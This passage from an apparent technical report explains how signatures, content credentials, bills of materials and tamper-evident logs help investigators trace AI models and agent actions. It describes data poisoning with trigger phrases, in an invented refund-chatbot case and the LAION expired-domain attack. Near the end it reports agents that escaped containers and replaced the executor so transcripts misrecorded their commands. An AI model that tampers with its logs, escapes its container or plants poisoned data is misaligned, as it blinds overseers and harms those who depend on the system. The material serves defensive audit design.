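Model signing does something narrower. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) introduced an OpenSSF tool for signing models of any format or size. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the tool hashes every file in the model's folder and writes the hashes and file paths into a manifest, which the developer signs. To check a model, a user runs the tool with the files, the signature and the identity of the expected signer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

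A valid signature shows that a model's files have not changed since the developer signed them. Google (2025) slightly overstates this when it says signing verifies that an application uses exactly the model its developers created, because weights altered before signing would also have a valid signature. Checking the signature would not have detected the faults in Claude and Grok described above, which came from prompts, settings and serving software rather than the signed files. It can still let investigators rule out swapped or corrupted weights within minutes.

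### How a content credential works

Content credentials are signed statements about the origin and editing of a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the specification, which photographers and news organisations adopted first, as a response to deepfakes. A camera, editing program or other tool creates a credential in four steps, and anyone can then check it:

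1. The tool writes assertions, which are individual statements about the file, such as when a camera took a picture or that an AI model generated it. One assertion holds a hash of the file's content. This binds the credential to that file.
2. It writes a claim, a short document that lists the hash of every assertion.
3. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate links the matching public key to a named organisation or product.
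4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, which it stores inside the file or separately.
5. A person who receives the file runs a program that recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list of approved issuers.

If someone changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the binding. If the forger updates the binding, that assertion no longer matches the claim, and if the forger updates the claim too, the signature is no longer valid. The forger could sign everything again with a new key, but the issuer of that key's certificate would not be on the trust list. An honest editor adds a new manifest that refers to the earlier one, so the file's history grows with each edit.

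Like any digital signature, a valid credential proves who signed which statements about a file, but not that the statements are true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that its multiple-exposure mode would sign an image the camera had not taken. The cryptography had worked, but the assertion was already false when the camera signed it. A data supplier could likewise sign a false statement that everyone in a dataset gave consent.

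Credentials are also easy to lose. Many websites remove metadata when a user uploads a picture, and a screenshot does not include the original's manifest. A missing credential is therefore not evidence of forgery. C2PA lets publishers add an invisible watermark, or store a fingerprint of the content, so that software can find the manifest in a database. Datasets have a similar problem. Converting a dataset to another format or taking a sample from it produces a new file that the old binding does not match.

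### Credentials for datasets and models

C2PA's format can describe datasets and models. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses it to record a model's whole development, from data preparation to deployment. A monitoring program runs alongside each step, hashes its inputs and outputs, and records its settings. The step itself runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can attest to which software ran there. A key from that environment signs the step's manifest, which also contains hashes of the manifests for the step's inputs, so a verifier can trace a deployed model back to its data. The manifests go into a public append-only log. In preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning the language model BERT, the system added less than 8% to training time.

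Atlas is much stronger evidence than a bill that a developer fills in by hand, because the monitoring program records what it observes. But its record starts with the first monitored step. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that Atlas makes it possible to detect undeclared inputs, which seems right only for inputs that pass through the monitored steps. If someone had mixed in poisoned data earlier, Atlas would record the hash of the mixture and produce a valid chain. Support for attesting to what runs on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, was also incomplete when they wrote.

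### A poisoned dataset found after release

An invented case shows how these formats would work together. In March a retailer fine-tunes an open model on version 1.2 of a public dataset of 200,000 customer-service conversations and deploys it as a chatbot that can issue refunds. In May the chatbot pays $9,000 to a customer who was owed nothing. In June a researcher reports that someone planted 300 conversations in version 1.2. In each, the customer uses an odd phrase and the agent approves whatever refund the customer wants.

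The retailer's investigators begin by searching its bills of materials for the dataset, and find it listed in the bill for the chatbot's model. They also have to search for that model's descendants, because if another team had fine-tuned it further, the new model's bill might list the chatbot's model as its ancestor without mentioning the dataset.

Next the investigators compare hashes. If the hash in the chatbot's bill matches the hash of version 1.2, the bill points to the poisoned file. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the retailer may have removed duplicates before training, which would change the hash but could leave all 300 planted conversations in place. To find out, they need the processed file or a record of the processing.

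The bill also names the dataset's publisher, and a C2PA manifest would show who signed it. Neither would identify the person who planted the conversations if the publisher had collected them from volunteers.

| Question | AI bill of materials | SLSA provenance | Model signature | C2PA manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models used the dataset? | Yes, if every bill lists it | Yes, if the build service recorded it as an input | No | Yes, if the models' manifests refer to it |
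| Who supplied it? | Names the supplier | May show where the job obtained it | No | Shows who signed it |
| Has the file changed? | Yes, if the bill has a hash | Yes, for files whose hashes it contains | Yes, for the model's files | Yes, for the file it is bound to |
| Did the data cause the refund? | No | No | No | No |
| What did the chatbot do in May? | No | No | No | No |

Friedman and Leiserson concede that a bill of materials "cannot fully capture the state or behavior" of an AI system at a particular moment. The investigators need the transcript for the bottom row. If it shows that the customer never used the odd phrase, the planted conversations are a much less likely explanation for this refund, although the model may still be dangerous.

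If the customer did use the phrase, the investigators can test the cause with repeated runs, as proposed for the PocketOS case. They can first run the model with and without the phrase, then run a model fine-tuned without the 300 conversations. The bill identifies the base model and dataset version they need, but someone must have kept the files.

Real datasets can be harder to trace. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) cites LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models. In 2023, more than a year after its release, a Stanford investigation found child sexual abuse material in it. LAION-5B consists of captions and links to images, not the images themselves. Two developers could hold identical copies of the list, with the same hash, and still have trained on different pictures because they downloaded them at different times. Attackers could exploit this by buying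 expired web domains that the list links to and replacing the images there. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that $60 worth of domains would have let them poison 0.01% of an earlier LAION dataset. An investigator would need hashes of the downloaded images as well as of the list to detect such a substitution.

### Incomplete and outdated inventories

The main objection to bills of materials is that they are incomplete and soon out of date. Most studies of their quality support this.

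*Mind the Gap* (2026) ran three widely used SBOM generators on the same JavaScript and Rust projects. The tools' outputs differed substantially in which dependencies they listed, and none ever filled in the mandatory supplier field. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that every tool it tested was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences. These results make a bill of materials less reliable for identifying who supplied a component, which is one of its main purposes.

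CISA is more optimistic, stating in its guidance that recipients can now expect SBOM data to be accurate, and that a company should be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect it if its SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. Neither expectation looks safe, because the tool that generated the SBOM may have missed a component that is in the product.

A missing link between components in an SBOM can similarly be misread as proof that no link exists. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, examined over 77,000 readable SBOMs from public code repositories and found that 52.9% did not record which components depend on which. A single automated project had produced nearly half of the files, but the share was still 42.3% when that project's files were excluded. Some security tools treat a component as unreachable if the SBOM shows no path to it. In a test on 18 SBOMs, this rule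 hid 5 of 14 flaws that attackers were known to exploit, including Log4Shell.

Bills of materials for AI models are even less complete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no bill scored above 69. Only 39% identified any dataset. Almost all had a description, but just 211 of the descriptions contained meaningful information. The tool probably caused some of these gaps. The field for training information was empty in every bill, and it is hard to believe that none of the developers had published any.

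Automation alone does not make bills of materials complete, although their supporters propose generating them automatically during the build. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) found that the software bills of materials (SBOMs) GitHub generates automatically lack supplier information and often exact versions. Completeness seems to depend more on whether the tool has a record of the exact components the build used or has to infer them afterwards. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* found that 74.4% of the dependencies detected in repositories had no explicit version, so a tool that reads only the repository often has to guess. A lockfile avoids this problem by recording the exact versions a build uses. In the data that Zięba-Kozarzewski collected, two tools that work from lockfiles left out the dependency links in at most 0.2% of their SBOMs, against 58% for Syft, a popular general-purpose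 tool. This comparison is rough because the tools serve different programming languages.

AIBoMGen, a system by Vandendriessche and colleagues, applies the same idea to training. Users submit a dataset, a starting model and settings to a platform, which trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting bill of materials. Generating the bill took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. To stop users from falsifying the bill, the platform does not let them run their own code. The prototype also handles only simple classification and regression tasks. A developer of large language models could not work under those restrictions today. The platform does not judge the quality of the data, and Vandendriessche and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets in a valid format "will evade detection".

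Generating a bill with every build keeps the latest one current, but investigators often need an older one. In the refund case, they need the bill for the model that ran in May, even if the retailer has replaced the model twice since. An operator should keep every old bill in append-only storage and write the hash of the current bill into each transcript. This is harder when another company hosts the model and changes it often. CISA warns that sending customers a new SBOM after every change to a cloud service could overwhelm both the provider and its customers. The provider could instead keep the bills itself and include an identifier for the current one in each reply, so customers could request the right bill after an incident.

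## How cryptography makes changes to a log detectable

An operator that keeps its transcripts and old bills of materials in append-only storage usually still controls that storage, and an intruder may gain control of it too. In July 2026, for instance, agents had administrator rights over the message board for a week before OpenAI copied it. If Artifactory had arranged the messages in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes, and an outsider had kept the tree's 32-byte top hash from 12 July, investigators could have checked that every message up to that day was still in place.

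Such a log is tamper-evident, which means that later changes to it can be detected but not prevented. Engineers build these logs in several layers, each of which makes up for a weakness in the one before.

### Hashes and hash chains

The simplest protection is to store a hash with each entry. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, though someone may eventually find one. The technical guide *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995 and that researchers broke it in practice in 2017. An operator that must keep records for decades should be ready to hash them again with a newer function while the old one is still secure.

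Separate hashes reveal accidental damage, but an intruder who edits an entry can simply compute a new hash for it, and one who deletes an entry can delete its hash too. A hash chain makes this harder because each hash also depends on the one before:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a block of zeros in place of an earlier hash. Suppose that someone changes the word "live" to "test" in a log of three entries (the hashes are invented and shortened to four characters):

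| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent finds a token | 4c1e | Unchanged | 4c1e |
| 2 | Agent asks to delete the live volume | 9a07 | Agent asks to delete the test volume | 16f2 |
| 3 | Host confirms the deletion | d35b | Unchanged | 7be8 |

The text of entry 3 is unchanged, but its hash is different because the calculation includes the hash of entry 2. To hide the edit, the intruder has to replace the hash of entry 2 and every hash after it. Anyone who recorded the hash d35b before the edit can still detect the change by comparing it with the new hash. The same comparison reveals deleted and reordered entries.

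Chains are slow to check, however. To prove that an old entry belongs to a chain, the operator must supply the links between that entry and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), estimated that such a proof could take 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their prototype, which used a tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

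### Merkle trees and their two proofs

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. In this tree for a log of eight entries, the letters a to h stand for the hashes of entries 1 to 8, and ab is the hash of a and b joined together:

```
                top value
              /           \
          abcd             efgh
         /    \           /    \
       ab      cd       ef      gh
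      /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d   e    f  g    h
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator hands over the entry and three hashes: d, ab and efgh. An investigator who already has the top value then takes four steps:

1. Hash entry 3 to get c.
2. Hash c with d to get cd.
3. Hash ab with cd to get abcd.
4. Hash abcd with efgh and compare the result with the top value.

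An inclusion proof for entry 3 in a log of eight entries consists of three hashes, which an investigator combines with the hash of entry 3 to recalculate the log's published root hash. If the operator had altered entry 3 after publishing the root hash, the result would be different, and finding three other hashes that produced the original root hash would require breaking the hash function. The investigator never sees the other seven entries, which may hold other customers' data.

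Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the proof for a log of a billion contains about 30, or 960 bytes.

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A log puts a 0 byte before each entry and a 1 byte before each pair of hashes when it hashes them. Without these different bytes, someone could join two hashes and pass off the result as an entry.

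An investigator who returns to a growing log also needs to know that nobody has changed the entries that were already there. A consistency proof shows that the old log is a prefix of the new one. Suppose an auditor saved the top value when the log had six entries. At that point it was the hash of abcd and ef. Now that the log has eight entries, the operator supplies abcd, ef and gh. The auditor makes two calculations:

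- abcd with ef must give the old top value.
- ef with gh gives efgh, and abcd with efgh must give the new top value.

Both calculations use the same abcd and ef, so both logs must begin with the same six entries. If someone had altered entry 2 in the meantime, abcd would be different and no set of hashes could satisfy both conditions. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. Crosby and Wallach point out that an auditor of a simple chain would have to examine every entry added between the two visits.

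Their 2009 prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures. Either speed would be enough for the hypothetical agent service considered earlier, whose 3.4 million tool calls a day average about 40 a second.

### Keeping the top value out of the operator's control

These proofs are useful only if the investigator has a top value that the operator cannot replace. As with the prototype log of Ojewale and colleagues, anyone who holds the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash. An ordinary computer could do this for a million entries within seconds.

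The holder of a log can also fork it by keeping two versions. An operator could show its insurer a log in which an employee approved a deletion and show the customer one in which the deletion never happened. Each version would pass every test when checked on its own. Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest log holder could evade Certificate Transparency's auditing this way, so its users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

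Signatures make a fork hard to deny. The operator signs each top value together with the number of entries. If two readers compare what they received and find different signed values for the same number of entries, they have proof that the operator's key signed two histories. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, the operator could then deny responsibility only by claiming that someone had completely compromised its system. The operator would also have to maintain both versions forever, because each reader demands that every new value extend the last one, but readers who never compared their values would not discover the fork.

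Timestamps stop an operator from writing a log in August and dating it July. A timestamping authority receives the log's top value and signs it together with the current time. However, an operator could get timestamps for two versions on the same day and later produce the more convenient one. Seyedkazemi Ardebili combines a signature, a timestamp and a Merkle log for each agent run.

A witness is an independent party that keeps the last top value it saw and co-signs a new one only after receiving a valid consistency proof. It needs very little storage and never sees the entries. Suppose readers accept a top value only if three of five witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so the operator could get two versions accepted only if a witness broke the rule. Crosby and Wallach achieve something similar by having the programs that submit entries pass the top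 values to several auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

Two operators can also act as witnesses for each other. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. If Cursor and Railway had exchanged hashes every hour, neither could later have changed its record of the PocketOS deletion without creating a mismatch with a hash in the other's log.

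Public anchoring means publishing the top value somewhere the operator cannot withdraw it. The Agent Flight Recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues designed, uses a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The recorder builds a Merkle tree for each batch of entries and links the batches:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

For batch *t*, *M*ₜ is the top value of the tree, and *R*ₜ is the value the recorder publishes, along with a pointer to the previous published value. If an operator deletes a whole batch, the next batch's pointer no longer matches anything. If one recorder publishes two values for the same batch, readers accept the earlier one and treat the later one as evidence of misconduct.

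Bindschaedler and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they argue that, of the methods they compare, only public anchoring works for parties who have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. Readers still have to learn from the operator which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Unless the operator had already named that account to the other party, it could secretly run two recorders under different accounts and decide after an incident which one to name. The blockchain also holds none of the entries, so if the operator loses or withholds them, the published value proves only that a log existed.

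### Forward security

An anchor protects everything up to the last published value. Newer entries need another defence, because an intruder who takes over the machine may find the signing key on it. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity, under which an intruder who steals the current key cannot use it to forge earlier entries.

Schneier and Kelsey achieve this by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, *A*₀. For entry number *j*, the logging machine does the following:

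1. It encrypts the entry and adds it to a hash chain, which gives the hash *Y*ⱼ.
2. It uses the current key, *A*ⱼ, to compute a tag for *Y*ⱼ. Only someone who has that key can compute the right tag.
3. It computes the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ), and destroys the old one.

Suppose an intruder takes control just after entry 500 and finds key *A*₅₀₁. To rewrite entry 300, the intruder would need *A*₃₀₀, which can't be recovered from *A*₅₀₁ because nobody can run the hash function backwards. The trusted machine kept *A*₀, so it can compute every later key and recognise a forged tag. The intruder can delete entries 300 to 500 but cannot write replacements without the lost keys. A proper log also ends with a closing entry, so the absence of that entry reveals the deletion.

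This protection ends when the intruder takes over, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs. If an AI agent gains control of its own recorder, investigators can rely on the earlier entries as much as before, but they need other evidence for anything later. Schneier and Kelsey add that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires write-once hardware or a paper printout. Tampering can be detected only when the log next reaches the trusted machine, so the logging machine should contact it more often where break-ins are more likely.

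The design also lets the trusted machine forge entries, since it holds *A*₀. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates creating the log from verifying it, so that the public can check the log. This better suits a dispute in which each side suspects the other.

Forward security relies on the logging machine being trustworthy at the start. An operator that planned to falsify its log could keep copies of all the keys. Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger is never trustworthy, so they require outside auditors from the first entry. A changing key protects an operator's log from intruders and misbehaving agents, but other people need witnesses or anchors to detect falsification by the operator.

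### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer contributes in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. They generated artificial agent runs of up to 10,000 tool calls, including file edits, database queries and requests for approval. They then attacked a log of 10,000 entries by editing, deleting or reordering entries, or by starting a fork, and tried each kind of attack at ten positions. The table gives the share of attacks that their verification program detected.

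| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The only changes the chain missed were to the last entry, because each entry's hash was stored in the next entry and the last one had nothing after it. With the Merkle tree, the program detected these changes too, by comparing the entry with the hash stored when the batch was complete. Only the anchor exposed forks, because each branch was valid on its own.

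The perfect scores show that the software carries out the mathematics correctly, but they don't measure how well it would withstand a skilled attacker. Each percentage comes from ten attempts in a single run. The result for the tree without an anchor also holds only if the attacker leaves the stored tree alone, and someone who controlled the machine could rebuild it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting the removal of the latest entries after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

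The prototype's tree also has a small flaw. When the entries do not fill the tree, the prototype repeats the last one, so the entries x, y, z and the entries x, y, z, z produce the same top value. The counter in each entry would reveal the repetition. Laurie and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the tree uneven, with a shape that depends only on the number of entries.

Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The extra delay of about 27 microseconds is negligible beside a request sent over the internet. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder was preparing an anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs. On these runs, the full system took about 14 microseconds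 more per event than a plain log. The five runs contained only 38 events in total, and the researchers used them to test speed but not the detection of tampering.

Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. The researchers estimated this by measuring the computation each anchor takes on a test network and multiplying it by assumed prices for the cheap network. The same anchors would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Smaller batches cost more but leave fewer entries exposed. If one event is logged per second in batches of 100, an intruder could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of entries. Batches of ten would reduce that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheap network to about $23.

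These results do not cover completeness, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call "an explicit non-goal". If an operator sends a command that bypasses the recorder, the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain and every proof succeeds. The links between batches reveal a missing batch, but not an event that never entered one. The researchers suggest running the component that passes on tool calls in a trusted execution environment, so outsiders can verify that nobody has modified it. They have not built this, and a compromised key could still defeat it. To find missing events, investigators must still compare the log with a separate record, as in the coverage test in the July investigation.

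Commercial products for recording agents offer less protection than the prototype. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that used cryptography to make tampering with stored traces detectable. Amazon's CloudTrail service signs hashes of its log files, but those files record requests to Amazon's cloud, not the text of an agent's prompts and responses. Customers must also trust Amazon, because it produces both the logs and the signatures.

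### Public logs in use

Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees on a very large scale for years. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the site's key belongs to its domain. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes that attack as a motive for the new system, which works as follows:

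1. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs that independent organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate.
3. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs.
4. Domain owners watch the logs for certificates that they did not request. Anyone who holds a timestamp can demand an inclusion proof, and a log that cannot provide one has broken its promise.

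The browsers' refusal partly solves the completeness problem, because most visitors' browsers will not accept a certificate that an authority has left out of the logs. Companies that provide tools to AI agents could adopt the same rule. A hosting company such as Railway could refuse to delete a volume unless the request included proof of an entry in an agreed log. An agent could then not delete a volume through that service without leaving a record.

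Apple already applies this rule to the software that runs its AI models. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes its service for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple enters a hash of every software build in a public append-only log and promises to publish the software within 90 days. A phone encrypts its request so that only servers that attest to running a logged build can read it. Apple promises only that nobody can remove a build from the log undetected, which fits a tamper-evident log, though Apple calls it "tamper-proof".

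In June 2026, Apple extended the service to servers in Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the transparency requirement is unchanged. InfoQ (2026) reports that the public will be able to inspect all the programs running on those servers and that Apple will pay researchers who find security flaws in them.

An investigator could use Apple's log to rule out a secret software change like the one that altered Grok's prompt, if the hash covered the prompt. The log would help little with most other questions. To protect privacy, the servers delete each request after answering it and have no general-purpose logging. If the model gave harmful advice, the investigator would have to get the conversation from the user. Under the 90-day allowance, phones may also rely for weeks on software that no outsider has examined.

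### The certificates that nobody noticed

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Cloudflare uses the address for a service that translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. An attacker who had one of these certificates and its private key, and who could intercept the traffic, might have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and entered the address by mistake.

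All twelve certificates were in public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs and sells a service that warns customers about certificates like these. Yet more than 18 months passed between the first certificate and a post about the problem on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then misfiled two direct reports and began its investigation on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) found that three of the certificates were still valid that day.

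Cloudflare wrote that it had "failed three times". Its monitoring did not alert staff to certificates issued for IP addresses. It had too many certificates for staff to review them all by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because there were so many alerts, it had also left them off for some of its domains.

The company found no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft's software did. Cloudflare also considers the discovery lucky, because most programs that use its address service do not require certificates to be in a log. Fina could therefore have left these certificates out of the logs.

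The logs were very useful once someone looked at them. Cloudflare had a list of nine of the certificates 15 minutes after it declared an incident, and it later established when Fina had issued and revoked all twelve. Fina had revoked several within minutes of issuing them, but they remained in the logs.

Problems in a log go undetected unless someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach point out that a dishonest logger can change an entry without being caught if it knows that nobody will audit that entry. The 1.1.1.1 certificates show that someone also has to read the entries. A program could have verified every hash in those logs and found nothing wrong, because the logs recorded Fina's certificates exactly as Fina had issued them. Only someone who knew which certificates Cloudflare had requested could recognise the others as unauthorised.

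An operator of AI agents therefore needs to arrange two kinds of checks. An outside party should collect the log's top value at least daily, demand a consistency proof, and raise an alarm if the value is late or the proof fails. Lateness matters because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, an operator can deliberately delay an anchor and leave recent entries open to change. The people who own the data and access tokens should receive alerts about actions that affect them, such as the use of a token to delete a volume. Cloudflare's experience suggests limiting these alerts to a number that someone can read. The operator can test both checks by altering an entry in a practice log and having an agent take a harmless but unauthorised action, then measuring how long anyone takes to respond.

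## When cryptography matters and when access control is enough

Hash chains and witnesses can reveal that a log has been changed. Access control, the permissions that determine who can write, read or delete entries, can prevent the change. Whether an operator needs cryptography as well depends on who might falsify the record. An intruder starts with no permissions and an employee has some, but the operator can grant itself any permission, so its own access controls cannot restrain it.

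### An outside intruder

An intruder who takes over a machine can usually edit the logs on it, so the operator should send each entry to another machine immediately. The US government's standard catalogue of security measures, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, deals with the protection of logs under the code AU-9. One addition to that control, which STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* reproduces, calls for keeping audit records on a physically different system, so that an intruder who compromises the audited system does not also get the records. For a company that runs AI agents, a good arrangement has four parts:

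- The logs go to a separate cloud account, with different administrators and passwords from the account that runs the agents.
- The recorder has a write-only credential, which lets it add entries but not read or delete them. On many storage services, saving a file under an existing name replaces the old file, so the operator must also turn on a setting that keeps every version.
- The account uses WORM storage, which refuses changes and deletions for a set period. Amazon's S3 service has one mode in which staff with a special permission can override the lock, and a stricter mode in which nobody can, although closing the whole account still destroys the data.
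- Another provider holds a second copy, in case the operator loses the first account.

An intruder who steals the recorder's credential can still add false entries or stop the real ones. The log account should therefore raise an alarm when a recorder that normally sends an entry every minute stops sending them. According to Open Security Architecture, the current version of AU-9 also covers alerting named people to any unauthorised access or change. Neither these measures nor cryptography can ensure that entries from a compromised machine are true.

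Cryptography becomes useful when the intruder may have reached the log account too. After a serious break-in, responders often do not know how far the intruder got. If someone outside the account holds a recent top value, they can check the log against it. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5.1 HIGH AU-9(3)* lists cryptographic protection of logs as a requirement only in NIST's "high" baseline, the set of controls for systems whose failure would do severe damage.

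### An employee

Some employees have legitimate access to both the agents and the logs. The usual remedy is separation of duties (AC-5 in NIST's catalogue). This includes keeping the people who administer access control from also administering audit functions, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. In an AI company, an engineer who can launch agents and change their permissions should not be able to delete transcripts, and whoever manages the transcripts should not be able to launch agents. An engineer who wanted to hide a mistake would then need a colleague's help. A company with only one or two engineers could have an outside firm administer the log account.

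When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 17a-4(f) in 1997, US stockbrokers mostly kept electronic records on optical disks, and the rule required write-once, read-many (WORM) storage. The SEC (2022) amended the rule to allow an audit trail instead. Suppose a broker's clerk changes an order from 500 shares to 50. With WORM storage, the original order stays and the correction is a new record. With an audit trail, the clerk can change the order itself, but the system must keep the time of the change, the clerk's identity and enough information to recreate the original.

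The audit-trail option relies on the software that keeps the trail, so a database administrator who could bypass that software might alter a record and its history together. Strict WORM storage would prevent this. The SEC accepted the audit-trail option partly because it let many brokers use their ordinary business systems, as the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains. Operators of AI systems should choose according to whether anyone has a good reason to edit the record. Staff need to correct incident reports and lists of approved tools, so an audit trail suits those, but WORM storage is better for transcripts because nobody needs to edit them.

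Either way, the rule's current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires more than protected storage. The system must automatically verify that its storage process is complete and accurate, and it must have a backup or similar redundancy. A senior executive or an unaffiliated third party must also promise in writing to supply the records if the firm fails to. AI operators could easily adopt that last requirement, and it would help an investigator whose requests the operator ignored.

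Rule 17a-4 cannot preserve messages that never enter a firm's recordkeeping system. The SEC has penalised many firms whose staff discussed business on unarchived messaging apps. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to propose clarifying or removing the test that determines which communications brokers must keep, partly because of lessons from that crackdown. Similarly, if an AI agent sends commands over an unlogged channel, those commands will be missing from the record.

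Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains with WORM storage sufficient for internal audit. This is right when the log's readers trust the company but not every employee. An internal auditor who keeps the latest hash can check the log without trusting its administrator. However, two employees who collude before an entry reaches the log can still defeat these protections.

### The AI agent

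Many agents can edit their own logs. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four open-source personal assistants, including OpenClaw, through their messaging channels. They tracked what happened with a monitor in the operating system's kernel rather than the agents' own logs. An attacker could tamper with the log files of three of the four. Linux can mark a file as append-only, but most agents write to an ordinary file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The mark also gives no protection if the agent runs with administrator rights, because an administrator can remove it.

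OpenAI had avoided this mistake in July 2026, because a separate mechanism wrote the transcripts. One agent that considered editing the log in its container noted that the log was "Not source of truth". But Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that executes tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran.

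Those entries were already false when they were written, so WORM storage, like a hash chain, would have preserved the false entries. NIST's guidance on write-once media, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Hardware Write-Once Media*, states that the control does not apply to records before they are written to the audit trail, which is when the agents interfered. The position of the recorder therefore mattered more than the protection of the log.

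| Position of the recorder | What it observes | What the agent could still falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's container | Anything that happens there | All of it |
| Outside the container, in the scaffold | The command the model requested and the result that came back | The results of commands that run inside the container |
| At the network gateway | Requests that leave the container and the replies, if the gateway can decrypt them | Nothing about what passed through, but commands inside the container are invisible |
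| At the service that receives the request | The request as it arrived, and its effect | The identity of the sender, if the agent used a stolen credential |

An operator should record from at least two of these positions, because an agent that falsifies a result in one log must also falsify it in the other. For dangerous actions, one of the two should be the receiving service.

### Three remedies for the July records

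One critic of the July records argues that trustworthy logging is an old and mostly solved problem, and proposes three remedies. The executor, the program that runs tool calls, should sign every entry with a key the agent does not hold. Entries should be hash-chained, forward-secure and timestamped, and survive resets. Any session that receives model weights or credentials should use remote attestation, in which hardware provides evidence of what software a machine has loaded.

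The strongest form of the signing proposal puts the whole executor on a machine the agent cannot reach. That would have blocked the July technique, which depended on replacing part of the executor, but the benefit comes from moving the executor. If OpenAI had only added signatures, an agent that had replaced part of the executor might still have gotten false results signed.

Even a well-placed executor can sign only what the container returns. An agent could replace its container's text-printing program with one that prints the wrong word, and the executor would put a valid signature on that word. Even with signatures, readers would have had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, because OpenAI would have held the signing key and could have signed an edited version.

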